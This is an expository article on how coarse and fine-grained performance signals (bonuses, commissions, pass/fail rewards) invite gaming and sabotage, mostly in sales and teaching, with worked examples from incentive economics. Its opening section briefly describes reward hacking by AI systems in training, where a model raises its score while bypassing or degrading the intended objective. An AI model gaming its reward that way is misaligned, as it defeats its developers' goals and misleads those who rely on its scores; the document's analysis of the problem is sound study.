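# Coarse and Fine-Grained Performance Signals: Gaming, Sabotage and the Design of Rewards

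## What coarse and fine performance signals are and how each can be gamed

A performance signal is a measure of someone's work that determines a reward, such as a sales total that sets a commission or a test result that sets a teacher's bonus. Coarse signals, such as pass or fail, letter grades and a bonus at a single cutoff, sort performance into a few levels, and a change in performance within a level doesn't change the reward. Fine-grained signals tie the reward to small differences in measured performance. Piece rates and sales commissions, for example, are forms of proportional pay, which rises by a fixed amount for each measured unit.

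Almost any performance measure can go up without the work getting better. The economics paper *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* defines gaming as an agent exploiting an incentive scheme in its own interest, at the expense of what the designer wanted. One way designers can respond is to change how finely the signal measures performance, though economists disagree about whether finer or coarser signals help. Gaming is an old problem in sales departments and school systems, and AI developers now face a version of it.

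In AI training, a reward is a score for a model's output that the training procedure pushes the model to raise. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) contrasts the typically two-valued rewards from automatic checkers with the typically continuous scores from reward models, which are trained to score another model's outputs. Reward hacking is gaming by a system in training. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe it as behaviour that maximises the score while bypassing or degrading the intended objective.

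### Three meanings of granularity

"Granularity" on its own means the number of performance levels a signal distinguishes. A pass/fail test has two levels, the grades A, B, C, D and F make five, and a count of units sold may have hundreds.

Writers also use "granularity" for how often work is scored, which can change while the type of score stays the same. In the field experiment behind *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance*, a Swedish retail chain kept quotas for its sales staff but made them daily instead of monthly. Monthly sales rose, mainly among weak performers, who had tended to give up in the last days of the month under the old plan. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly uses "reward granularity" for the difference between scoring a model's whole response once and scoring each step of its reasoning separately.

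Performance signals also differ in how many criteria they use. An employer can judge a shop assistant on sales alone, or on sales, returns and customer complaints. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) cover training methods that score a model's answer against a written list of criteria. They distinguish splitting a goal into checklist items from choosing how much text to score at a time.

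These meanings are hard to keep apart in practice, because coarse signals can add up to a finer one. Shan and Shao write the total reward under a list of criteria as a weighted sum of the scores on each one. Ten pass/fail items therefore produce a total with 11 levels if the weights are equal, and up to 1,024 if they are not. Similarly, a seller who earns a fixed bonus for each day they meet a quota can end a month of 25 working days at any of 26 pay levels. Comparing a checklist with a single overall score therefore rarely isolates the effect of resolution.

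A cutoff at 100 units is an absolute signal, since each seller's pay depends on that seller's own total. A prize for the best seller is a relative signal, since it depends on rank. Economists call such a scheme a tournament. Either type can be coarse or fine. One prize for first place reduces a ranking to two levels, while pay that rises with every place has as many levels as there are sellers. Gaming affects the two types differently. If every seller adds ten fake units, more of them clear an absolute cutoff, but their order stays the same. Neal (2011), in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, points out a related advantage of making teachers compete for a fixed pool of money, which is that they cannot easily turn the scheme into a general pay rise for no extra effort.

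Coarsening a signal is also different from weakening the incentive attached to it. Incentive strength is how much the reward changes when measured performance changes. Cutting a commission from 10 dollars a unit to 5 weakens the incentive without changing the signal's granularity. Replacing the commission with a bonus for reaching a cutoff coarsens the signal, but it may make the incentive much stronger for a seller just short of the cutoff. Mehta (2018), writing about teachers' pay, distinguishes a scheme's structure, such as linear bonuses or a tournament, from its strength, such as the slope of the bonus or the size of the prize. If a firm replaces a generous commission with a token pass/fail award and cheating falls, the cause may be the smaller reward rather than the smaller number of levels.

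### Forms of gaming, and sabotage

Gaming takes several forms, and they need not respond in the same way to a change in granularity.

- Misreporting: the worker falsifies the measure itself. Gardner, Wong and Butler (2025), in *How Salespeople Game the System*, describe salespeople who create fake customers.
- Shifting timing: the work is real, but the worker moves it to the period in which it pays best. A seller who has already met December's quota holds a signed order back until January.
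- Neglect of unmeasured work: the worker drops valuable tasks that the measure misses. Economists call the underlying difficulty the multitask problem. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, found that objective incentives lowered pupils' outcomes outside the tests, compared with subjective ones. The AI survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts the same kind of neglect as reward hacking.
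- Choosing easy cases: the worker improves the average by changing who is in it. Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic (2020), in *Incentive Design in Education*, cite research on schools that exempted disadvantaged pupils.

Sabotage differs from gaming one's own measure because it lowers someone else's. A salesperson who deletes a message from a colleague's customer gains nothing under an ordinary commission, but may move up a place in the ranking if pay depends on rank.

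*Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, 2007), which surveyed managers at car dealerships, divides gaming by its cause. Distortion comes from a plan that puts the wrong weights on different parts of the job from the start. Manipulation comes later, when employees learn something their employer doesn't know and use it to raise the measure. This distinction helps in thinking about cutoffs. A seller on a constant commission earns the same amount for the next unit all year, whereas a seller with a bonus for reaching a cutoff learns as the year goes on whether the next unit is worth nothing, the whole bonus or something in between.

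### A commission and a bonus compared

Suppose an employer can offer a seller either 10 dollars for each unit sold or a single payment of 200 dollars for reaching 100 units. The seller can fake sales, but each fake unit has a cost equivalent to 6 dollars, which covers the effort, the risk of getting caught and any guilt. The seller knows the number of real sales before deciding whether to fake any.

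On commission, each fake unit brings in 10 dollars and costs 6. That is a gain of 4 dollars for the best seller and the worst alike, so everyone fakes, up to whatever limit they face. (The limit might be the number of false orders that a manager would overlook.)

Under the bonus, a seller with $r$ real units needs $100-r$ fakes, which are worth the cost only if $6(100-r)$ is less than 200. A seller with 67 real units needs 33 fakes, which cost 198 dollars, and so gains 2 dollars. With 66 real units, the fakes cost 204 dollars and faking loses money. A seller with 100 or more real units already has the bonus. So only sellers with 67 to 99 real units fake. If faking became cheaper, some sellers with fewer real units would fake too.

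If the cost of faking a unit rises to 12 dollars, sellers on commission lose 2 dollars on each fake and have no reason to cheat. On the bonus, a seller with 84 real units needs 16 fakes, which cost 192 dollars, so sellers with 84 to 99 real units still gain by cheating. At any cost below 200 dollars a unit, at least the seller with 99 real units has a reason to cheat.

One hundred real units earn 1,000 dollars on commission and 200 dollars on the bonus. A higher base salary could make up the difference without changing the sums above, because base salary does not depend on the measure.

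Suppose a sales force has 100 sellers, one at each total from 51 to 150 real units, and each can get away with at most 40 fake units. If faking costs 6 dollars per unit, all 100 sellers cheat under the commission, reporting 4,000 fake units in total, and 33 cheat under the bonus, reporting 561. If faking costs 12 dollars per unit, no one cheats under the commission, but 16 sellers still cheat under the bonus, reporting 136 fake units.

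If faking costs every seller the same amount per unit, the ranking of the plans depends on whether that cost is above or below the commission rate. In real workforces the cost varies. Neal notes, for example, that teachers probably differ in their distaste for cheating. Suppose that 30 of the 100 sellers can fake at 6 dollars a unit and the other 70 at 12. The commission now leads 30 sellers to cheat. If sales are spread evenly from 51 to 150 units in both groups, the bonus leads about 21 to cheat. If all 100 sellers instead have real sales between 84 and 99 units, all of them cheat under the bonus. The ranking reverses because more sellers are just below the cutoff, even though their costs of faking haven't changed.

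The comparison changes again if we count fake sales in that crowded sales force. On commission, 30 cheats with 40 fakes each make 1,200 false sales. On the bonus, with sellers spread evenly between 84 and 99, the 100 cheats need an average of only 8.5 fakes each, which makes 850. The bonus leads more than three times as many people to cheat but produces fewer false sales. An employer worried about a culture of dishonesty could reasonably choose the commission, while one worried about the accuracy of the sales figures could choose the bonus.

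### How noise smooths a cutoff

The seller in the example knows the exact number of real sales. Usually, though, the result depends partly on luck, because a customer may cancel or a pupil may sleep badly before the test. Luck considerably changes the incentives at a cutoff, both to work honestly and to fake results.

Let $m$ be the total that the seller expects, $v$ the luck, which averages zero, and $T$ the cutoff. The seller earns the bonus $B$ if $m+v$ is at least $T$. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of luck, the chance of success is $1-F(T-m)$, and the expected bonus is $B[1-F(T-m)]$. The gain from raising $m$ by a little is the derivative of that expression:

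$$\text{marginal return on the bonus} = B\,f(T-m)$$

Here $f$ is the probability density of luck, so $f(T-m)$ is roughly the chance that the final total lands within a one-unit band at the cutoff. The marginal return is the bonus times the density of the measure at the cutoff. Under proportional pay at a rate $b$, luck averages out and expected pay contains the term $bm$, so the marginal return is $b$ at every level of sales. Neal works through both cases for a teacher, who keeps adding effort until the marginal return equals the marginal cost.

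For the 200-dollar bonus, with luck that follows a normal distribution, the marginal return to one more unit looks like this:

| Expected total | Luck with standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 8 | Standard deviation 20 | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.89 dollars | 9.97 dollars | 3.99 dollars | 10 dollars |
| 92 | 0.01 | 6.05 | 3.68 | 10 |
| 84 | 0.00 | 1.35 | 2.90 | 10 |
| 76 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 1.94 | 10 |

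The returns are the same at equal distances above the cutoff. When luck plays a small part, the incentive is strong at the cutoff and almost absent eight units away, but as luck plays a larger part, the incentive becomes milder and reaches nearly everyone. Macartney and colleagues use the same expression in their model of teachers who face a fixed test target. A teacher's return to helping a pupil follows a bell shape around the target that widens as test scores get noisier. Their estimates from North Carolina suggest that teachers aimed about three points above the official target, which would make sense as insurance against a bad day.

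With a standard deviation of 8, a seller who expects to sell exactly 100 units has almost the same incentive under the bonus as under the commission, so a signal with two levels need not be weak. In Neal's model, a bonus matches a piece rate for someone who expects to land on the cutoff if it equals the rate divided by the density of luck at zero. But if the density falls too quickly away from zero, the expected prize may not make up for the total effort, and a teacher does better by not trying. Neal also warns that if the cutoff is far too high, some educators will keep their effort low and treat the scheme as a lottery.

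Noise also changes who cheats. In the faking example, sellers now have to decide whether to fake sales before they know their luck, which has a standard deviation of 8. If each fake costs 12 dollars, nobody on the bonus cheats any more, because an extra unit is never worth more than 9.97 dollars. If each fake costs 6 dollars, the sellers who cheat are those who expect between 81 and 107 real units, whereas before they were those with 67 to 99. Sellers far below the cutoff stop cheating, and some who would probably have passed honestly now pad their totals to be safe.

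All of this depends on when the seller has to act. A seller who can add false orders on the last evening of the year, after the last real customer has paid or cancelled, knows the total exactly. For that seller, the cutoff is as sharp as in the example without noise, no matter how much luck affected the year's sales.

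## The case for fine-grained measures

Economists who favour fine-grained measures make two arguments. One is that detail about results is evidence about effort, so an employer who discards it will reward effort less accurately. The other is that pay should rise in a straight line with the measure, because workers exploit bends and jumps in the pay schedule.

### Detail as evidence of effort

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an employer who can see results but not effort. Results depend partly on luck, so paying for them exposes the worker to risk, and a worker who dislikes risk wants higher average pay in return. With better evidence about effort, the employer can give the same incentive while exposing the worker to less risk. Holmström proved that adding a signal to the contract can benefit both sides if and only if it gives information about effort that the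 existing measure does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

Let $x$ be the existing measure, $y$ the new signal and $a$ the worker's effort. The new signal is worthless when the joint probability of $x$ and $y$ factors as $f(x,y;a)=g(x,y)\,h(x,a)$. Effort then appears only in the factor without $y$, so anyone who knows $x$ learns nothing more about effort from $y$.

Coarsening a measure can discard information about effort. Suppose a seller who works hard expects to sell 100 units and one who loafs expects to sell 84, with normally distributed luck and a standard deviation of 8. A total of 99 is nearly six times as likely if the seller worked hard, while a total of 60 is about 3,000 times as likely if the seller loafed. A bonus with a cutoff at 100 treats both totals as failures, and a loafer is only about twice as likely to fail as a hard worker. The seller with 99 units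 loses the bonus even though the total is good evidence of hard work.

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the rule for the best contract when the worker chooses between high and low effort:

$$\frac{1}{u'(s(x))}=\lambda+\mu\left[1-\frac{f_L(x)}{f_H(x)}\right]$$

Here $s(x)$ is the pay for result $x$, and $u'$ is the value to the worker of one more dollar at that pay. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive, and $f_L$ and $f_H$ are the probability densities of the result under low and high effort. Pay is above a flat wage when the result suggests high effort and below it when the result suggests low effort, and the difference grows with the strength of the evidence.

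Some detail has no value under this rule. If a homeowner's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglars take, the insurer learns nothing about the precautions from the size of the loss. The best insurance policy then charges a fixed deductible for any break-in and covers the rest, so a signal with two levels works as well as the exact loss.

According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists regard the principle as the most robust result in this field, and some researchers judge chief executives' pay by checking whether the contracts leave out informative signals. But Holmström's proof assumes that the signal costs nothing to obtain or use, and it doesn't show how much the signal is worth. Holmström also noted that, under a mild technical condition, an employer can gain from a new signal even when using it only to sort cases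 into two groups, and he suggested that this might explain why such simple contracts are common.

Holmström's lecture describes a case, found by the economist James Mirrlees, that complicates this argument. In the example above, a hard worker ends up below 60 units about three times in ten million, and a loafer about once in 740. An employer could therefore set the cutoff at 60 and make the penalty so harsh that even a one in 740 chance of it deters loafing, while the hard worker bears almost no risk. Mirrlees proved that, if penalties have no limit, the employer can get as close as it likes to the result of observing effort directly by making the cutoff more and more lenient and the penalty harsher and harsher. In this model a pass/fail scheme can be nearly perfect, so the value of detail can't by itself explain why pay should rise in a straight line with output.

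Holmström calls the Mirrlees scheme extremely unrealistic. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, objects more broadly to theories of this kind because a contract that used every informative variable would be overwhelmingly complex. Even a contract based on one variable can depend so heavily on the assumed probabilities that a small error in them leads the employer to overpay or fail to motivate anyone.

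### Why a straight line

The Mirrlees scheme relies on the worker choosing effort once and having no other way to respond. A real salesperson watches the sales total grow and adjusts effort along the way. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) model a worker who can do this in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*.

The seller from the previous section earns a 200-dollar bonus for reaching 100 units, so the value of one more sale depends on how close the seller is to 100 and how much of the year is left. Suppose luck accumulates evenly over the year, with a standard deviation of 20 units for the full year. In January, one more sale adds about 4 dollars to the expected bonus of a seller on course for exactly 100 units. If the seller is still on course for 100, it adds about 14 dollars with a month left and about 29 with a week left. For a seller on course for 84 units,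 the gain starts at 2.90 dollars, drops to about 30 cents with a month left and is practically zero in the final week. The gains are the same for a seller on course for 116, who is almost certain of the bonus by the last month. The bonus therefore encourages sellers near the cutoff to rush late in the year and the rest to coast, and those who coast may also save their remaining customers for next year. A commission of 10 dollars per unit would give every seller the same incentive all year.

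In Holmstrom and Milgrom's basic model, the worker makes one sale or none in each period and chooses how hard to work after seeing everything that has happened so far. The employer pays at the end and can base pay on the whole history. The best contract pays a base sum plus a fixed amount per sale, regardless of when the sale was made. The same result holds in a continuous version, where effort sets the average growth of a randomly fluctuating total.

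The result needs strong assumptions. The worker's attitude to a given risk must stay the same however much the worker has already earned, and the cost of effort must be equivalent to money. The conditions of work must also stay the same, so that neither past luck nor the date changes the problem the worker faces. Carroll (2015) argues in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* that linear pay results more from this sameness over time than from the worker's freedom to exploit complicated rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves thought that the main attraction of linear pay was its robustness, and that their model didn't capture this as well as they wished.

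The model also separates the shape of pay from its strength. When the worker's output is effort plus luck, the best share of output to pay the worker is

$$\alpha^*=\frac{1}{1+r\sigma^2c''}$$

where $r$ measures the worker's dislike of risk, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of luck and $c''$ is how fast extra effort becomes more costly. If the product $r\sigma^2c''$ equals 1, the worker keeps half of each extra dollar of output. If the variance doubles, the share drops to a third. An employer with a noisy measure should therefore make the line flatter, and the model gives no reason to break it into steps.

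Only some kinds of detail are useful in the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that the best contract need not use all the available information. In their setting, the employer needs the exact number of sales but can ignore when each one happened. The employer scores the work only once, but on a fine scale.

### Jensen's argument about budgets

Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, applied similar reasoning to company budgets and concluded that firms should stop tying pay and promotion to targets. Jensen, a Harvard Business School economist, described a typical bonus plan for managers. Pay stays flat until results reach about 80 per cent of the target, jumps there, then rises with results up to a cap, often at 120 per cent of the target.

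Each bend in the plan changes what a manager gains by moving results between years. A manager just short of the hurdle brings sales forward and delays expenses. One with no hope of reaching it does the reverse, since a worse result this year doesn't reduce his pay and makes next year's bonus easier to earn. Managers close to the cap also hold results back. At one maker of heavy equipment, managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in the right quarter. They then finished assembling them in a warehouse near the customer, at great expense.

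Managers start lying before the year begins, because they help to set the targets their bonuses depend on. In another of Jensen's cases, a vice-president at a drinks company deliberately forecast low sales so the forecast would be easy to beat. The production staff believed the forecast, and the whole region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season.

Jensen proposes a linear bonus, which pays managers the same amount for each extra unit of profit, with no hurdle and no cap. The bonus for a given profit is then the same whatever the budget predicted, so managers lose nothing by forecasting honestly. They also gain nothing by moving profit from one year to another, apart from any interest on getting a bonus sooner. The firm must fix the formula in advance, though, because managers again have a reason to hold back if it uses this year's results to raise next year's standard.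 Jensen suggests setting the formulas several years ahead, but admits that this is hard.

Jensen's evidence is weaker than his confidence suggests. Much of it is company scandals and anecdotes, with no comparison group of firms on linear pay. He cites a review of more than 500 goal-setting studies, about 90 per cent of which found positive effects. One survey of real organisations found an average improvement of 16 per cent. Jensen replies that such studies miss the costs of gaming. He guesses that these costs usually exceed the benefits, but concedes that good statistical evidence was lacking.

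One laboratory experiment he describes also suggests a limit to what changing pay can achieve. Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues studied people who had come close to a goal. These people lied about their performance 48 per cent of the time when reaching the goal earned them money, and 34.8 per cent of the time when it did not. People told only to do their best lied 14.8 per cent of the time in similar circumstances. A firm that adopts linear pay but keeps announcing targets may therefore still see much of the lying.

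### Gambling when pay curves upwards

Managers can game even a pay scale with hundreds of levels if pay doesn't rise in a straight line with results. Jensen considers a bonus that rises faster as results improve, paying 10,000 dollars at 80 per cent of budget, 12,000 at 100 per cent and 20,000 at 120 per cent. A manager who meets the budget every year averages 12,000 dollars a year, while one who alternates between 80 and 120 per cent averages 15,000 for the same total output.

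In January 2001 Chrysler introduced a dealer incentive plan with roughly this shape. The plan paid dealers nothing below about 75 per cent of a monthly sales target, 150 dollars a vehicle from there to 100 per cent, 250 dollars from 100 to 110 per cent, and 500 dollars above that. In April, Chrysler's sales fell by 18 per cent while the industry's fell by about 10 per cent. Jensen thinks dealers who saw that they would miss the target pushed sales into May. Chrysler's chief executive blamed confusion about how the plan worked, and the sales figures don't show which explanation is right.

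Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020), in *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, worked out how employers should respond to such behaviour. In their model, a worker exerts effort, privately sees an interim result and can then take any gamble that leaves the average result unchanged. Suppose a fund manager will earn a bonus of 200,000 dollars for finishing the year with a profit of 100 million, and has made 80 million by November. If the profit stays at 80 million, the manager gets no bonus. A bet with a four-in-five chance of reaching 100 million and a one-in-five chance of falling to zero raises the expected bonus to 160,000 dollars.

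The same calculation works at any profit below the cutoff. With 50 million the best gamble is worth 100,000 dollars, and with 30 million it is worth 60,000. Gambling in effect turns the bonus into a linear payment of 2,000 dollars per million of profit, up to the cutoff. An employer who offered that payment directly would pay the same on average, give the same incentive to work and avoid the gambles. Barron and colleagues prove more generally that an employer does at least as well with a contract under which the worker has nothing to gain from gambling. If the worker is indifferent to risk and can't lose more than a fixed amount, the best such contract is linear.

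For a worker who dislikes risk, pay under the best contract may rise more slowly at high results than at low ones. The theory is therefore a stronger argument against pay that rises faster at high results than it is for pay that rises at a constant rate. The model also covers a worker who chooses when sales take place, since bunching sales into one period has the same effect as a gamble.

This conclusion depends on which gambles are available. In *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, Palomino and Prat (2002) also let a manager control a portfolio's riskiness, but found that under general conditions the best contract was a fixed bonus for results above a threshold. Their manager chooses from a limited family of risks, while Barron and colleagues allow any fair gamble. The case for linear pay is therefore strongest where workers have many ways to reshape their results and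 the employer can't list them.

### Guarantees against unknown actions

Carroll starts from that ignorance. In his model, the employer knows some of the actions a worker could take, suspects there are others, and judges each contract by the worst that could happen. Suppose a worker receives a third of output, and the employer knows of one action that would leave the worker with 400 dollars after the cost of effort. The worker will choose a different action only if it leaves them at least as well off, so their expected pay must be at least 400 dollars. The employer keeps two dollars for every dollar the worker receives, so the employer is sure of at least 800 dollars on average.

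A bonus can guarantee the employer far less than a share of output does. Suppose the known action costs the worker 100 dollars and produces either 900 or 2,100 dollars of output, with equal chances. A one-third share and a 1,000-dollar bonus for reaching an output of 1,200 dollars would each leave the worker with 400 dollars on average. But the worker may also have an effortless alternative that produces exactly 1,200 dollars slightly more than 40 per cent of the time and otherwise nothing. Under the bonus, the worker would prefer this alternative, and the employer would be left with about 80 dollars on average. Under the one-third share, it would earn the worker only about 160 dollars on average, so the worker would turn it down.

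Carroll proved that no contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one, for any set of known actions that could make hiring the worker worthwhile. The proof assumes that both sides care only about average money, that the employer can't pay the worker less than some minimum, and that the unknown actions are varied enough. Kambhampati (2022) later showed in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that an employer who picks at random between linear contracts can usually do better, so Carroll's result holds only among contracts without a lottery.

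Carroll also says that the model doesn't suit jobs in which the worker can gain a lot privately from bad behaviour, such as stealing the output. Both his model and that of Barron and colleagues assume that the employer measures the output it cares about, which isn't true when a seller invents customers.

### When workers can fake the measure

The informativeness principle has a similar weakness. Holmström's proof treats a seller's total as the result of effort and luck, so a higher figure can be evidence of harder work. If sellers can report sales that never happened, the last few units may depend more on willingness to lie than on effort, in which case recording them precisely mostly measures lying.

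Jensen admits that linear pay does nothing to stop a manager from overstating results, since each extra unit reported still raises the manager's pay. He proposes good control systems and severe penalties. In his lecture, Holmström treats manipulation as a second activity that raises the measure but has no value to the employer, which is a version of the multitask problem. His remedy is to make pay rise less steeply with the measure.

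How flat a reward should be depends on what faking costs. Lauzier (2021), in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts*, modelled an entrepreneur who can secretly borrow money to inflate a firm's reported profit. If each extra dollar of faked profit costs the same, the best contract removes any reason to fake by never letting the reward rise faster than the cost of faking.

The proof replaces the bonus with a scale that pays people as much for their honest results as they would have netted by cheating. In the earlier example, the bonus is 200 dollars for 100 units, and each fake sale costs the seller 6 dollars. A seller with 90 real units fakes ten, at a cost of 60 dollars in effort and risk, and comes out 140 dollars ahead. The employer could instead pay 140 dollars for an honest 90. Doing the same for every seller gives a scale that starts at 2 dollars for 67 units and rises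 by 6 dollars a unit to 200 dollars at 100. Sellers are as well off as before at each real total, so their incentive to work is unchanged. They gain nothing by faking, and the employer saves money.

This supports a finer scale over a single jump, though the resulting scale is flat below 67 units and above 100. A full commission of 10 dollars a unit would fail Lauzier's test at every point, because the commission on a fake sale is more than the cost of faking it.

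The conclusion changes if small lies cost little and large ones cost a lot. Lauzier cites earlier work by Keith Crocker and Joel Slemrod, in which the only contract that prevents all manipulation pays a flat amount, which gives no reason to work. If pay rises even slightly with reported performance, a small lie is worthwhile. To get effort, the employer has to accept some faking, and Lauzier shows that this can remain the best choice even when faking is costly. Bonus contracts can do well because they provide strong incentives while keeping the expected waste on manipulation fairly low.

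Suppose that faking $z$ sales costs a seller $z^2/4$ dollars, so the first fake costs 25 cents and the twentieth costs 9.75 dollars. With a commission of 10 dollars a unit, every seller fakes 20 sales. In the earlier sales force of 100 people, with one at each total from 51 to 150, that makes 2,000 false sales. Under the 200-dollar bonus, only the 28 sellers with 72 to 99 real units cheat, and they report 406 false sales in total. The employer would have to cut the commission to 2 dollars a unit to reduce faking to about that level, and to less than 25 cents to stop it completely.

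But the false figures are easier to correct under the commission. If everyone adds 20 sales, the differences between sellers remain accurate, and an employer who works this out can subtract 20 from each total. Under the bonus, all 28 cheats report exactly 100, and the employer can't tell a real 72 from a real 99. This advantage depends on sellers finding it about equally hard to fake sales. If one seller can fake 40 sales as easily as another can fake five, the employer can no longer tell from the totals who sold more.

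## The case for coarse measures

Economists have defended coarse measures for several unrelated reasons, some to do with gaming, some with how hard people work, and others with the cost of judging or paying people. It helps to keep these reasons separate, because a scheme that makes people work harder may also give them more reason to cheat.

### Neglect of unmeasured work

The multitask problem is a form of gaming in which people drop useful work that the measure misses. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines the dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid for scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which standardised tests mostly miss. In the paper's model, the critics can be right even if the test measures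 basic skills perfectly.

In the model, a teacher divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. If the teacher is indifferent to risk, the best bonus for each unit of the measured task is

$$\alpha_1=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the school of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$, which comes from the teacher's costs of effort, is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose a unit of test preparation is worth 10 dollars to the school and displaces 0.8 units of other teaching. If that other teaching is also worth 10 dollars a unit, the best bonus is 2 dollars. If it is worth 15 dollars a unit, the formula gives minus 2 dollars, so the school shouldn't reward test results at all.

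This argument works only if people do some unmeasured work without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that employees enjoy working up to a point, and that within this limit they divide their time as the employer asks.

Suppose a teacher is happy to spend 10 hours a week preparing lessons. Pupils need both test practice and discussion, and we can model their learning as the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. If the school pays a fixed salary and asks for five hours of each, learning is 25. If it pays even a cent for each extra mark on the test, the teacher has a reason to spend all 10 hours on test practice, which would reduce learning to zero.

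Now suppose the school pays a single bonus if the class reaches a pass mark. The effect depends on how much test practice the class needs to get there:

| Hours of practice needed to pass | Hours of practice given | Hours of discussion | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The bonus does less damage than payment per mark in all four classes. But it still does a lot of damage in the class that can only just pass, and the fixed salary does at least as well in every class. The multitask problem is therefore a reason to weaken incentives, and a coarse bonus does that only for people far from the cutoff.

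The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite also concerns the strength of incentives. Firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, this difference depends on who owns the restaurant. A franchisee bears the cost of letting it run down, but a salaried manager with a large sales bonus could neglect it at the company's expense.

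Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a related model, drawing on work by the economist George Baker, that also covers effort spent purely on raising the measure. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the effects of two activities on what the employer wants, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are their effects on the measure, the best bonus rate is

$$b^*=\frac{f_1g_1+f_2g_2}{g_1^2+g_2^2}$$

Suppose a seller can make real sales, each worth 20 dollars to the firm, or fake ones, which are worth nothing. The measure counts both equally. Making $a$ sales of either kind costs the seller $a^2/2$ dollars. The best bonus is then 10 dollars a sale, which leads the seller to make 10 real sales and 10 fake ones. The real sales are worth 200 dollars and all the sales together cost 100 to make, which leaves a gain of 100 for the firm and seller to share. With a bonus of 20 dollars, the seller makes 20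 of each. The real sales are worth 400 dollars, but the total cost is also 400, so nothing is left.

This model gives no reason to prefer steps to a straight line. Gibbons's examples of distorted incentives include both shapes. Sears paid its car mechanics a commission on repairs, and they talked customers into unnecessary work. The food company Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, and they changed the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to keep earnings growing steadily.

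Changing the pay formula may not be enough to weaken an incentive. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) point out in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* that teachers may teach to the test even when their pay ignores the scores, because good scores can make a teacher look talented and lead to a later pay rise or a better class. If a school pays a pass/fail bonus but still shows its head teacher the exact scores, it has coarsened only part of the reward.

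### Opinions that nobody can check

Many employers also reward qualities that no formula can measure. Gibbons notes that at Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer famous for its piece rates, about half of a worker's pay was a bonus that depended on a supervisor's opinion of the worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability. When pay depends on opinions, the employer may game the measure instead of the worker. If a bad review saves the firm a bonus, it has a reason to give bad reviews to good workers.

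One remedy is to fix the firm's total payout. If a bad review lowers the worker's pay, the difference goes to an outsider or is destroyed, so the firm gains nothing by lying. Economists call this money burning. It wastes money whenever a hard worker makes a bad impression by chance, which is a reason to use it rarely.

Macleod (*Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, 2003) found that the best contract varies pay less when the performance measure is an opinion than when others can verify it. Qian (*Three Essays on Subjective Performance Evaluation*, 2014) describes the extreme version, in which the firm pays the same for every result except the worst possible one.

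William Fuchs, another economist, reached a similar conclusion about a worker whom the firm judges repeatedly, and Qian compared Fuchs's scheme with a graded one. Suppose a worker can work each month, at a personal cost of 90 dollars, or shirk. A month of work leaves a good impression 60 per cent of the time, and a month of shirking does so 30 per cent of the time. The firm pays at the end of two months and can't pay less than zero. Qian's formulas give these figures:

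| | Penalty only after two bad months | Penalty for each bad month |
|---|---|---|
| Size of penalty | 750 dollars | 300 dollars a month |
| Firm's total cost | 750 | 600 |
| Average amount wasted | 120 | 240 |
| Average pay to the worker | 630 | 360 |

Both schemes give the worker just enough reason to work. With the single penalty, shirking for one month raises the chance of two bad impressions from 16 to 28 per cent. Those 12 percentage points of extra risk of losing 750 dollars cost the worker 90 dollars on average, exactly what a month of shirking saves.

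The coarser scheme halves the waste but costs the firm 150 dollars more, because a penalty that the firm rarely uses has to be large, and the firm must promise that much money before it can threaten to take it away. Fuchs and Qian recommend different schemes because Fuchs minimizes waste and Qian minimizes the firm's cost. Qian also shows that Macleod's extreme result depends on the assumption that ruin is infinitely bad for the worker. Without that assumption, the best contract may raise pay gradually, or pay nothing below a threshold and the full amount above it.

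Firms rarely burn money in practice. They could give it to other employees instead, but Qian warns that colleagues would then profit from a worker's bad review and might sabotage the worker to cause one.

In *Relational Incentive Contracts*, Levin (2003) studied promises that no court can enforce, which a firm keeps only because it wants its relationship with the worker to continue. This limits the bonus that the firm can credibly promise. Levin found that the best contract has just two levels of pay, because a limited bonus draws the most effort when the firm pays all of it for any result that is good enough evidence of effort, and none of it otherwise. If the measure is subjective, the best contract also ends the relationship after poor performance. Georgiadis and Szentes (2018) point out in *Optimal Monitoring Design* that the two-level result relies on the worker being indifferent to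 risk.

Similar reasoning applies to colleagues' opinions. Deb, Li and Mukherjee modelled a team whose members report privately on one another. In the best contract, a colleague's report affects a worker's pay only if the team's output is at its lowest level and the report is the worst possible.

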